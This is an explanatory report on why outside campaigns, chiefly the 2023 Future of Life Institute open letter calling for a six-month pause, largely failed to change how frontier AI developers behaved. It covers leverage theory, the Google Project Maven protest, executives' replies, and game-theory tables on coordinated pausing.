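# Outside campaigns that failed to change how frontier AI developers behave, 2023 to 2026

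## What outsiders can use to press an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write software, draft documents and answer questions on almost any subject. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June 2026, largely because of its early focus on business customers.

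Since 2023, several campaigns by people who neither run nor own AI companies have tried to change what those companies do. An open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Protest groups held street demonstrations calling for a pause or a complete stop. Critics of military AI objected in January 2024, when OpenAI dropped the ban on military use from its usage policy, the rules it sets for customers. The companies mostly carried on, probably in large part because refusing did them little harm.

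### Leverage

Leverage here means the ability to make refusing a demand worse for a company than accepting it, an idea that comes from research on protest. Luders (2012), in *Local Struggles*, explains the results of local civil rights campaigns in the United States by two costs that each target weighed. The disruption cost is the harm the protest will do if the target holds out, and the concession cost is the harm the target will suffer by giving in. Turner and De Fazio, summarising his theory, add that the target's perception of these costs predicts the outcome, and that the press and rival movements can shift that perception.

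So a campaign can gain leverage by threatening more or by asking for less. Publishing a safety document takes some staff time and may embarrass the company. A company that stops training new models while its rivals continue could lose its place in the market, so campaigners who demand this need a threat as large as that loss. King (2011) expects disruption to matter especially against companies, because a few senior managers make the decisions and outsiders have few other ways to influence them.

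### Who can make refusal costly

Customers can press a developer by no longer paying for its products. Anthropic is the easiest company to examine, because in October 2026 it filed an S-1, the prospectus an American company submits before selling shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year. About 80% came from businesses that pay according to use, and much of the company's revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has also promised cloud providers at least $475 billion, much of it regardless of demand, so losing many customers at once would hurt the company quickly.

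Anthropic's customer base makes it harder for campaigners to put pressure on the company. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) argues that companies selling to the public are more exposed to public feeling than a company like Palantir, a data-analysis contractor that relies on large clients. By that measure, Anthropic is now much closer to Palantir than to a consumer company. It is also trying to keep its business customers from leaving by offering lower rates to those that sign multi-year contracts they cannot cancel. King (2008), a study of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, found that they succeeded more often against companies whose sales were already falling, whereas Anthropic's first-half revenue had risen 1,300%.

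Suppliers could act even faster. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by other companies, and a provider that switched off the machines would interrupt the service the same day. But according to Kahn, Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and SpaceX's AI business together expect at least $389.9 billion from Anthropic, so a campaign would have to give them a reason to risk that money. Google owns its data centres, so a campaign against it would have almost no supplier of this kind to press.

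Investors can vote, sell their shares or refuse to put in more money, but all of these work slowly. Votes would achieve little at Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share, which the seven founders hold through their own company, will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting stock, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects the majority of the board. Withholding money would also do little for now, because Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). With that much cash, it can ignore an unhappy shareholder for a long time, provided its revenue keeps pace with its computing bills.

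Courts can order a company to pay damages or to stop what it is doing, often after years of litigation. Judges generally require claimants to point to a broken law and an injury of their own. This requirement is easier to meet for an author whose books a company copied than for people who fear a catastrophe, because the harm those people predict has not yet happened to anyone identifiable.

Governments have the most force and can act quickly when they choose. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order at 5:21pm on 12 June 2026. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer that day. An Associated Press report carried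 by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order on vetting new models before release, but participation was voluntary for developers.

Campaigners can't count on the government as an ally, though. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that states often have more reason to rely on powerful companies than to constrain them, because the companies add to national strength. In June 2026 the government was acting on its own worry that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (get around their built-in safeguards).

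Employees can refuse work, resign, or tell the press what they know. Resignations take months to harm the company, but employees have still won the clearest victory over a large AI company so far, at Google in 2018.

### How to tell whether a campaign worked

Judging a campaign requires knowing what the campaigners demanded, what the company did afterwards, whether it would have done the same without the campaign, and what indirect effects followed. A direct effect is a change the company itself makes in response to the demand. An indirect effect is a change in law, public opinion or the campaign movement that may later affect the company.

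It is hard to tell whether a campaign changed a company's behavior, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it. The evidence is circumstantial: the timing of the decision, what managers said while they were deciding, and whether rivals that faced no campaign made the same choice. A company that announces a safety measure a month after a protest may have planned it a year earlier.

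A campaign can have an effect even if the situation afterwards looks the same as before. The June 2026 order is an example, although it came from a government and not from campaigners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described a return to the status quo, with both models available again to their previous users within three weeks. But Anthropic had meanwhile promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. So the order did have an effect, though a somewhat smaller one than these promises suggest, because Anthropic had already tested Fable's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before launch and part of the promise extended what it was doing anyway.

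A campaign can also have an effect by preventing a change. Belfield borrows the idea of a veto player, someone whose agreement is needed for a change to happen. If the military and a company's managers both want to start weapons research but the researchers refuse to do it, the researchers have prevented a change, even though an observer would see nothing happen.

### Project Maven

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from military drones. Employees then petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project, and to adopt and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

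More than 3,000 employees had signed the letter by the time the New York Times reported on it in April. About a dozen employees resigned. More than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. That afternoon, one of the protesters sent a celebratory email to the employees who had signed the letter, by then over 4,000, and wrote that Greene had also ruled out similar contracts with the Defense Department (The Star, 2018). Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that included a pledge not to pursue technologies that "cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

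The staff had asked Google to cancel Maven and to promise never to build warfare technology. Google instead let the contract run until it expired in 2019, and its AI principles still allowed other work with militaries. Still, although Google had at first defended the work, the staff got most of what they wanted in about three months.

Google probably would not have dropped the Pentagon contract without pressure from its employees. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, reported that the company was "hoping to head off a rebellion by employees", and the timing is consistent with that. The indirect effects are harder to establish. Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos that summer to oppose selling facial recognition to governments, and in October Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract. Two years later, Belfield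 cautiously concluded that activism had paused the relationship between the US military and technology companies, and had perhaps complicated it permanently.

### Why scarce staff had a hold

Belfield attributes the win to bargaining power, which he defines, following labour economists, as the "ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree", together with the ability to bear one's own costs. AI researchers in 2018 had plenty of both. Estimates of the talent pool ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000 people, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. A company that lost such people could not easily replace them or keep going with only a few staff, while the researchers could easily find similar jobs elsewhere. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, also said in 2019 that there were not enough researchers to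 go round, so each of them had a lot of power.

The threat to leave was also believable. In a small survey of British technology workers that Belfield cites, 16% of those in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. But he also notes that unions are nearly absent and that non-disclosure agreements, which can keep people quiet even after they leave, are common.

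Outsiders lack the leverage that employees have. They cannot resign from Google, for example, so Google does not have to replace them. They can embarrass a company and perhaps disrupt its work briefly. To apply stronger pressure, they have to persuade a customer, an employee or an official to use leverage that outsiders do not have.

Employees' leverage over developers has weakened. Google removed its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the US military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the number later reached about a thousand. Management replied that Google "proudly" works with the military and would continue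 to.

Both of Luders's costs had moved against the staff. Layoffs had made resignation a weaker threat, and a former employee who had quit over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that made organising easy. Some staff did not know about the letter. Google also had more to lose by conceding. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court, but Google's managers could see what might follow a refusal. It is difficult to say which of the two shifts mattered more, since they happened together.

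Some employees still leave over the issue. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported the departure of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, in October. Others are trying to unionise. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that DeepMind's London office, about 1,200 people, would soon vote on a union, whose organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. If they win it, an engineer could refuse military work and keep the job, a guarantee that signers of the Maven letter did not have.

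## March 2023: the open letter asking for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. Microsoft and Google were rushing to release their own chatbots.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated its open letter 22 March, and newspapers reported it on the 29th. The institute's staff wrote it under their president, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist. They consulted Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits.

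### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not arrange a pause quickly.

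The proposed pause covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, so companies could go on selling GPT-4 itself. The organisers wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer and easier to understand. The labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers create AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, mark AI-generated content and make companies liable for harm, among other things.

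The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, acknowledged that the work the letter called for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Twelve days later, the institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments, described the demand differently, as a pause until the labs had protocols to ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Nobody in 2023 knew how to prove that about a large language model, so on this reading the pause might never have ended. A company weighing the request could not tell whether the institute wanted six months or an indefinite halt, which would cost far more. The institute was clearer in 2025, when it called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and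 strong public support.

The organisers also quoted OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased computing power. The organisers replied, "We agree. That point is now." The quotation was well chosen because OpenAI had already accepted the principle, but the company had never said when that point would come, so it could decline without contradicting itself.

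### Measuring "more powerful than GPT-4"

There was no agreed measure of how powerful a model was. Kahn (2023) pointed this out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* on the day the news broke. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised the same problem in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

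The institute answered that the total computation used to train a model was a good proxy for its power. A pause could therefore apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, though the organisers did not give a number.

The proxy had good evidence behind it. OpenAI had found that a simple formula described how its models improved:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training computation and L is the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The other letters are constants, which OpenAI estimated from much smaller models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Since b is negative, the loss falls towards a floor, c, as computation grows. The formula predicted GPT-4's loss accurately.

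Computation is also easier to monitor than ideas or data. The institute pointed out that a model like GPT-4 needed thousands of specialised chips running for months, and that only a few companies supplied the chips.

The institute had set its limit at GPT-4, but OpenAI had kept that model's training computation secret, citing competition and safety. The institute's policy brief relied on an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch, a research group, who put GPT-4's training computation about 700% above that of the next largest model, Google's Minerva. If he was right, Google could have trained a model with nearly eight times Minerva's computation and still have complied.

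The demand was lopsided, even though the organisers asked all key actors to take part. Their threshold would have stopped OpenAI's next model at once and left most competitors with room to grow, unless one of them was already training something larger in secret. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the computer scientist Spinellis objected that the demand was aimed mainly at OpenAI and gave other companies, including many that employed signatories, time to catch up. Tegmark told Reuters that "this is not about one company".

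A limit on computation also becomes less restrictive as methods improve, because a better method can produce an equally capable model with less computation. OpenAI's formula held for models that the company trained in the same way. The institute conceded in its brief that better chips and algorithms would reduce the resources needed. Tegmark went further that September in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He noted that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, and took this as proof that much smaller hardware could match GPT-4. The problem would probably have been small over six months, but regulators would have had to keep lowering the limit during a longer pause.

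A low loss also does not show what a model can do. OpenAI reported that some abilities remained hard to predict and gave the example of a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. For the organisers, this unpredictability was a reason for a pause, since they objected to training "unpredictable black-box models". It also meant that no computation threshold could separate safe models from dangerous ones.

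### Who would check, and what refusal would cost

The organisers did not say who would verify the pause, but in the April brief they recommended that governments monitor the use of computing power in data centres and require chip sellers and cloud companies to check who their customers were. They also wanted firmware, the software built into a chip, to alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.

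None of this was in place. The United States had a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and its export licences covered chips going to certain foreign destinations but not training at home. The brief noted that Chinese companies had got round the export rules by renting computing power from cloud providers. Tegmark told Albergotti that the largest chip clusters use megawatts of power and that "you can detect it from space". That would help an inspector find a data centre but not determine whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

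The lack of verification was a serious flaw because of how the institute expected the pause to work. The organisers believed that the labs "themselves would like a pause" but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. If so, each company mainly needed assurance that the others had stopped. In the spring of 2023, its only evidence would have been its rivals' word or perhaps a leak.

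A company that refused to pause faced no penalty. The organisers did not call for a boycott or a strike and had no power to impose fines. They could only appeal to governments, none of which had offered to impose a moratorium. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning who opposed the letter, wrote that the pause was not realistic without government enforcement, which he considered "awful innovation policy". In Luders's terms, the disruption cost was close to zero, and the concession cost for OpenAI was at least six months of its lead.

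*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a more complete design for a pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers are told and pause related work. They all resume once the developers meet stated safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of all participating companies. A company would know in advance what would stop its work and what would let it restart. However, the weakest version is entirely voluntary and depends on public pressure, as the 2023 letter did.

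A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, gave up on voluntary restraint. He concluded in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside", by lawmakers.

### Who signed

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May, and its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put the number above 30,000 by September. The count on the institute's website had reached 31,810 by 2026.

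Some of the early names were false, including those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute said that someone had shared the embargoed letter on social media and that people had maliciously added names before it was ready. It then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

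Besides Bengio and Russell, the well-known signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari, economist Daron Acemoglu and physicist John Hopfield, an inventor of neural networks. But almost nobody who signed could stop a large training run. The institute's selection of the most prominent signatories includes no executive from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic or Meta.

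Of the letter's signers, Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy came closest to running frontier AI developers. Mostaque ran Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Leahy ran a smaller lab called Conjecture. Neither company was known to have trained a model near GPT-4's size, so both men would have given up very little by pausing.

Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, all research scientists at DeepMind, also signed. They at least worked for a company the pause was meant to bind, and employees could hurt a developer in ways outsiders could not, as the Maven campaign had shown. But three signatures did not amount to a staff revolt, and the letter did not commit them to refuse work if DeepMind carried on.

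The organisers' favourite precedent was the pause of the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) and then agreed on safety rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference. The 2023 letter was weaker because most of its signatories were asking other people to stop, whereas many of the biologists who called for the earlier halt ran the laboratories concerned and could begin by stopping their own work.

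Many of the 37 expert signatories who later gave interviews or filled in questionnaires had neither expected nor advocated a pause. They signed the letter because they thought companies were releasing advanced AI too fast, and some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down.

### Elon Musk and xAI

Musk's signature got the most attention and probably did the most damage to the letter's credibility. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and been its largest early donor, but left its board in 2018 and later criticised its turn towards profit. On 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the letter's date, he incorporated X.AI in Nevada. Reporters found the filing in mid-April. Musk announced xAI on 12 July, and the company released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

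Elon Musk signed the letter, which asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. By xAI's own figures, its first Grok model was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk could have built it even if every company had obeyed the pause. This makes it hard to see his signature as a promise to hold back.

The dates do not show that the letter was a scheme to slow OpenAI down, though. Musk had warned about runaway AI for years. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and the institute said that signatories outside the small group it consulted learned of it only when asked to sign. But the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, giving about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer. Even Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, which favored a slowdown, said that Musk had "AI ambitions of his own".

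### Critics and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whom the letter cited. Its first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They argued that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They pointed to exploited workers, data taken without permission, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They supported some of the letter's proposals, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

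The institute replied that it also cared about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers, and that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive". The concerns are compatible, but a pause on larger models would have left every existing product on sale, so the harms that Gebru and her colleagues described would have continued even if every company had complied. The proposals on liability and auditing might have helped, but few people noticed them alongside the call for a pause.

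Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a related complaint about hype. He suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain by making their products sound so powerful. The organisers accepted that they might be wrong about how far AI would advance, but thought the consequences too serious to ignore if they were right. AI has become far more capable since then, so the charge of hype has held up less well than the complaint about priorities.

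Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the institute was asking for far too little. He did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger, but he wrote in TIME on 29 March that six months would be better than nothing and that he respected those who signed. He worried about AI smarter than people and doubted that anyone could calculate in advance which training run would produce it. He wanted an indefinite halt, as did PauseAI, a protest group that formed that spring.

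If Yudkowsky was right about the danger, a six-month pause would have made little difference. But a larger demand would have been harder for the companies to accept, and the organisers could not enforce even a six-month pause.

Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, said in early April that he did not think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges". The organisers had in fact asked every leading lab to pause. When critics worried that other countries would use the time to catch up, the organisers replied that six months was too short. Tegmark later told Albergotti that people exaggerated the problem of China, because the Communist Party was afraid of losing control to a Chinese company's superintelligence. That fear gave Beijing a reason to restrain its own companies eventually, but it did little to assure American companies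 that this would happen in the next six months.

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the AI start-up Inflection, dismissed the letter in September 2023 as virtue signalling that had achieved nothing. He had an interest in saying so, since Inflection was training its own large models. But Tegmark conceded part of the point that same month, telling Albergotti that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". Tegmark said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he considered the letter an overwhelming success by that standard.

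There is some evidence that this was not an excuse made up after the fact. In April, the institute addressed its recommendations to governments "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". Yet in their FAQ of 31 March, the organisers had described a pause by the racing companies as their "central hope". Tegmark may well have expected a refusal, but he had publicly asked for a pause, and no company agreed to one.

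## After March 2023: why no laboratory paused

No company agreed to a six-month pause, which would have ended on 22 September 2023 if it had started on the date of the letter. But the developers broke the letter's terms less often than press coverage suggested. The organisers had only asked them not to train models stronger than GPT-4, and most of the models they released in those months were weaker.

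### Six months of releases and fundraising

OpenAI mostly built on GPT-4. On 23 March it announced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT browse the web and use other companies' services, and in May it opened them to paying subscribers. In late September it enabled ChatGPT to hold spoken conversations and interpret pictures. The letter did not deter investors. In April OpenAI completed a share sale of more than $300 million at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion, as Babu reported in *OpenAI closes $300 million funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation*.

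On 10 May, Google released a new model, PaLM 2, and announced at its annual conference that it was already training a more ambitious one, Gemini. When it released Gemini in December, Google reported that the largest version outscored GPT-4 on most standard tests. That makes Gemini the clearest known case of a laboratory going against what the organisers had asked for.

Anthropic raised $450 million in May and released Claude 2 on 11 July. On 25 September, three days after the six months ran out, it announced that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July and let almost anyone download it, so a later pause could not have withdrawn it. Musk's xAI launched in July and then trained a small prototype. None of these models was generally considered stronger than GPT-4.

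Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) concluded that the pause had been "more like a firing gun". That captures the industry's mood, but some of the article's evidence has little to do with the letter's terms. It cited ChatGPT's new voice and image features, for example, and Meta's plans for chatbot personas on its social media sites. The organisers had wanted a public commitment that outsiders could verify, and no developer gave one.

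Anthropic came closest to pausing when, on 19 September 2023, it published a policy that would require it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. But Anthropic would decide when that had happened, and it did not pause that year. It thanked ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models, for help with the policy, so the idea had at least one source other than the letter.

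### OpenAI and GPT-5

On 13 April an interviewer at an MIT event asked Altman, who appeared by video, about the letter. An earlier version of it had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," Altman replied, according to Gizmodo, and called the letter "sort of silly" in that sense. On 16 May he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. In June he said the company was "nowhere close" to starting, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

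The six months after the Senate hearing ended in mid-November, well after the proposed pause would have ended. If Altman was telling the truth, OpenAI may therefore have done much of what the organisers wanted without agreeing to it.

Outsiders could not check Altman's statements. Analysts at Morgan Stanley had concluded in February, from Nvidia's chip sales, that GPT-5 was already in training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2024 that GPT-5 had been in development for more than 18 months and had gone through at least two large training runs. The project would therefore have started by June 2023. But developers prepare extensively before a large run, so Altman's statements could still have been accurate.

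OpenAI was also working on a model called Arrakis, which was supposed to make ChatGPT cheaper to run. Its engineers began in late 2022, and the company had dropped the launch by the middle of 2023, according to Victor and Holmes in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback*. Despite the timing, this does not appear to have been a concession to the letter. Arrakis had failed to meet expectations, and Fortune (2023) reported that its cancellation disappointed some executives at Microsoft.

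The delay to GPT-5 was not a direct effect of the letter either, because Altman had reasons to wait that did not depend on it. He said in June that OpenAI still needed new ideas for GPT-5. He told the senators that the company was so short of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, that it would be better off if people used its products less. In April, Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* that Altman no longer saw much future in simply making models bigger.

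OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published on 5 April, described more than six months of safety work on GPT-4 before its release, and called for effective global governance of AI "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". The post did not mention the letter, though it looks like a reply to it, and OpenAI had finished the safety work before anyone signed the letter. SiliconANGLE (2023) instead linked the post to President Biden's call, hours earlier, for AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products.

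The letter probably had one small effect on OpenAI. In response to repeated questions about it, Altman revealed part of the company's training plans, which gave rivals some idea of what OpenAI would do next.

### How the executives answered

Sundar Pichai responded for Google on the *Hard Fork* podcast on 31 March. When a host suggested that he could simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* that Pichai thought a pause could not work without governments. He was otherwise friendly about the letter, which he took as an attempt to start a conversation.

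Altman objected to a timed pause, telling the senators that "the frame of the letter is wrong", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. He thought developers should have to meet safety standards and pass audits before training a model. If everyone stopped for six months, he asked, "do we pause for another six?" He expected that OpenAI would one day need to stop because it had found something it didn't understand, but he saw no reason to stop yet.

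An agreement among all developers would have resolved Pichai's objection, at least as he stated it, but Altman did not think the danger justified a pause even if everyone took part.

Other executives dismissed the letter. Meta's Yann LeCun wrote that he disagreed with its premise. Aidan Gomez, who ran the start-up Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Musk said in June that he had never expected anyone to agree and had only wanted to state his view "for the record".

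Several senators at the May hearing ruled out a law to make companies pause. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that rival countries would keep developing AI. Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race," and pointed out that no institution existed to enforce a pause.

Even Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur who was the signatory on the witness panel, did not defend the letter's main demand. He said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to stop companies from releasing systems to about a hundred million people without outside review, but was not sure that they needed to pause training. Josh Hawley, the senator who had raised the letter, moved on to the idea of letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Lawsuits could at least have made carelessness expensive for the companies, which the letter's organisers could not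 do.

### Two companies deciding whether to pause

Pichai's question about what others would do is a standard problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is overall for each company, with A's number first.

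| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

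Trust between companies would not be enough to bring about a pause, because a company that was certain its rival would pause would still gain by continuing. Inspections would not help either if a company that failed one suffered no consequences.

A penalty for continuing can solve this problem. Suppose a company loses an amount f whenever it continues. If the other company pauses, continuing is worth 4 − f and pausing is worth 3. If the other company continues, continuing is worth 2 − f and pausing is worth 1. Pausing is better in both cases once f is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, continuing brings 2.5 or 0.5, while pausing brings 3 or 1. Both companies then pause, and neither incurs the penalty.

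Both are also better off with the penalty, getting 3 each instead of 2. So an executive can sincerely ask for regulation that he would never impose on his own company alone. This may be part of what Pichai meant about governments, although asking for regulation that nobody has drafted is also an easy way to decline to pause.

The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that continue, a penalty of 1.5 lowers the expected payoff by only 0.75, and continuing is again the better choice. The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only A faces it, A pauses and B continues, so A's payoff falls from 2 to 1 while B's rises from 2 to 4. Campaigners who put pressure on a single developer are asking it to accept that result, and they may slow down AI very little even if they succeed.

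Now suppose each company prefers a joint pause to any other outcome, perhaps because its leaders fear what they might build. A joint pause is worth 4, and continuing alone is worth 3. The other numbers stay the same.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A should now do whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by pausing and 3 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing. Let q be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will pause. On average:

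- pausing is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q
- continuing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Pausing is better for A if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause (q above one half), so A will then pause even without a penalty for continuing. Public promises and inspections are enough if they can raise A's confidence above one half. If they can't, both companies will continue, even though neither wants to.

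In the first table, the same calculation gives 1 + 2q for pausing and 2 + 2q for continuing. The payoff for continuing is higher by 1 at every value of q, so no amount of assurance changes the decision.

Real developers choose more than once, which can sustain a pause even with the payoffs in the first table. Suppose that A and B face the same decision every year, and that each will pause until the other breaks the agreement and then never pause again. A company that breaks it gets 4 once and 2 a year afterwards, instead of 3 every year, so it gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. A company does at least as well by keeping the agreement if it values each year's results at least half as much as the previous year's.

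The threat of retaliation can hold companies to a pause only if each can see what the other is doing and expects the race to go on. In September 2023 Tegmark told Albergotti that many developers hoped the technology would give them enough power to stop everyone behind them. A company that believes this has little reason to fear retaliation, because it expects to win before its rivals can respond.

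### Tegmark's explanation

Tegmark's explanation of why no laboratory paused mostly fits the second table. He told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, but that competition had trapped them in a "race to the bottom" and no company could pause alone.

Tegmark went into more detail in an interview with Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, which AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the "pause" letter* reprinted. He said that a company that paused alone would lose to its competitors, and then its chief executive "will be replaced with someone who doesn't want to pause". This suggests that a chief executive might prefer a joint pause to being ahead, while the shareholders prefer to be ahead. If the shareholders can replace the chief executive, the company will behave as in the first table, and assurance won't be enough. Tegmark therefore wanted governments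 to set safety standards that would force everyone to pause.

It is hard to know how many leaders really wanted a pause. The evidence is mostly Tegmark's impression of private conversations, and an executive talking to the organiser of the pause letter had good reason to sound sympathetic. Musk's decision to start xAI doesn't show whether he wanted a pause, because in both tables the best response to rivals who continue is to continue. Tegmark explained the decision the same way, saying that Musk wanted a pause but, without one, felt he had to "stay in the game".

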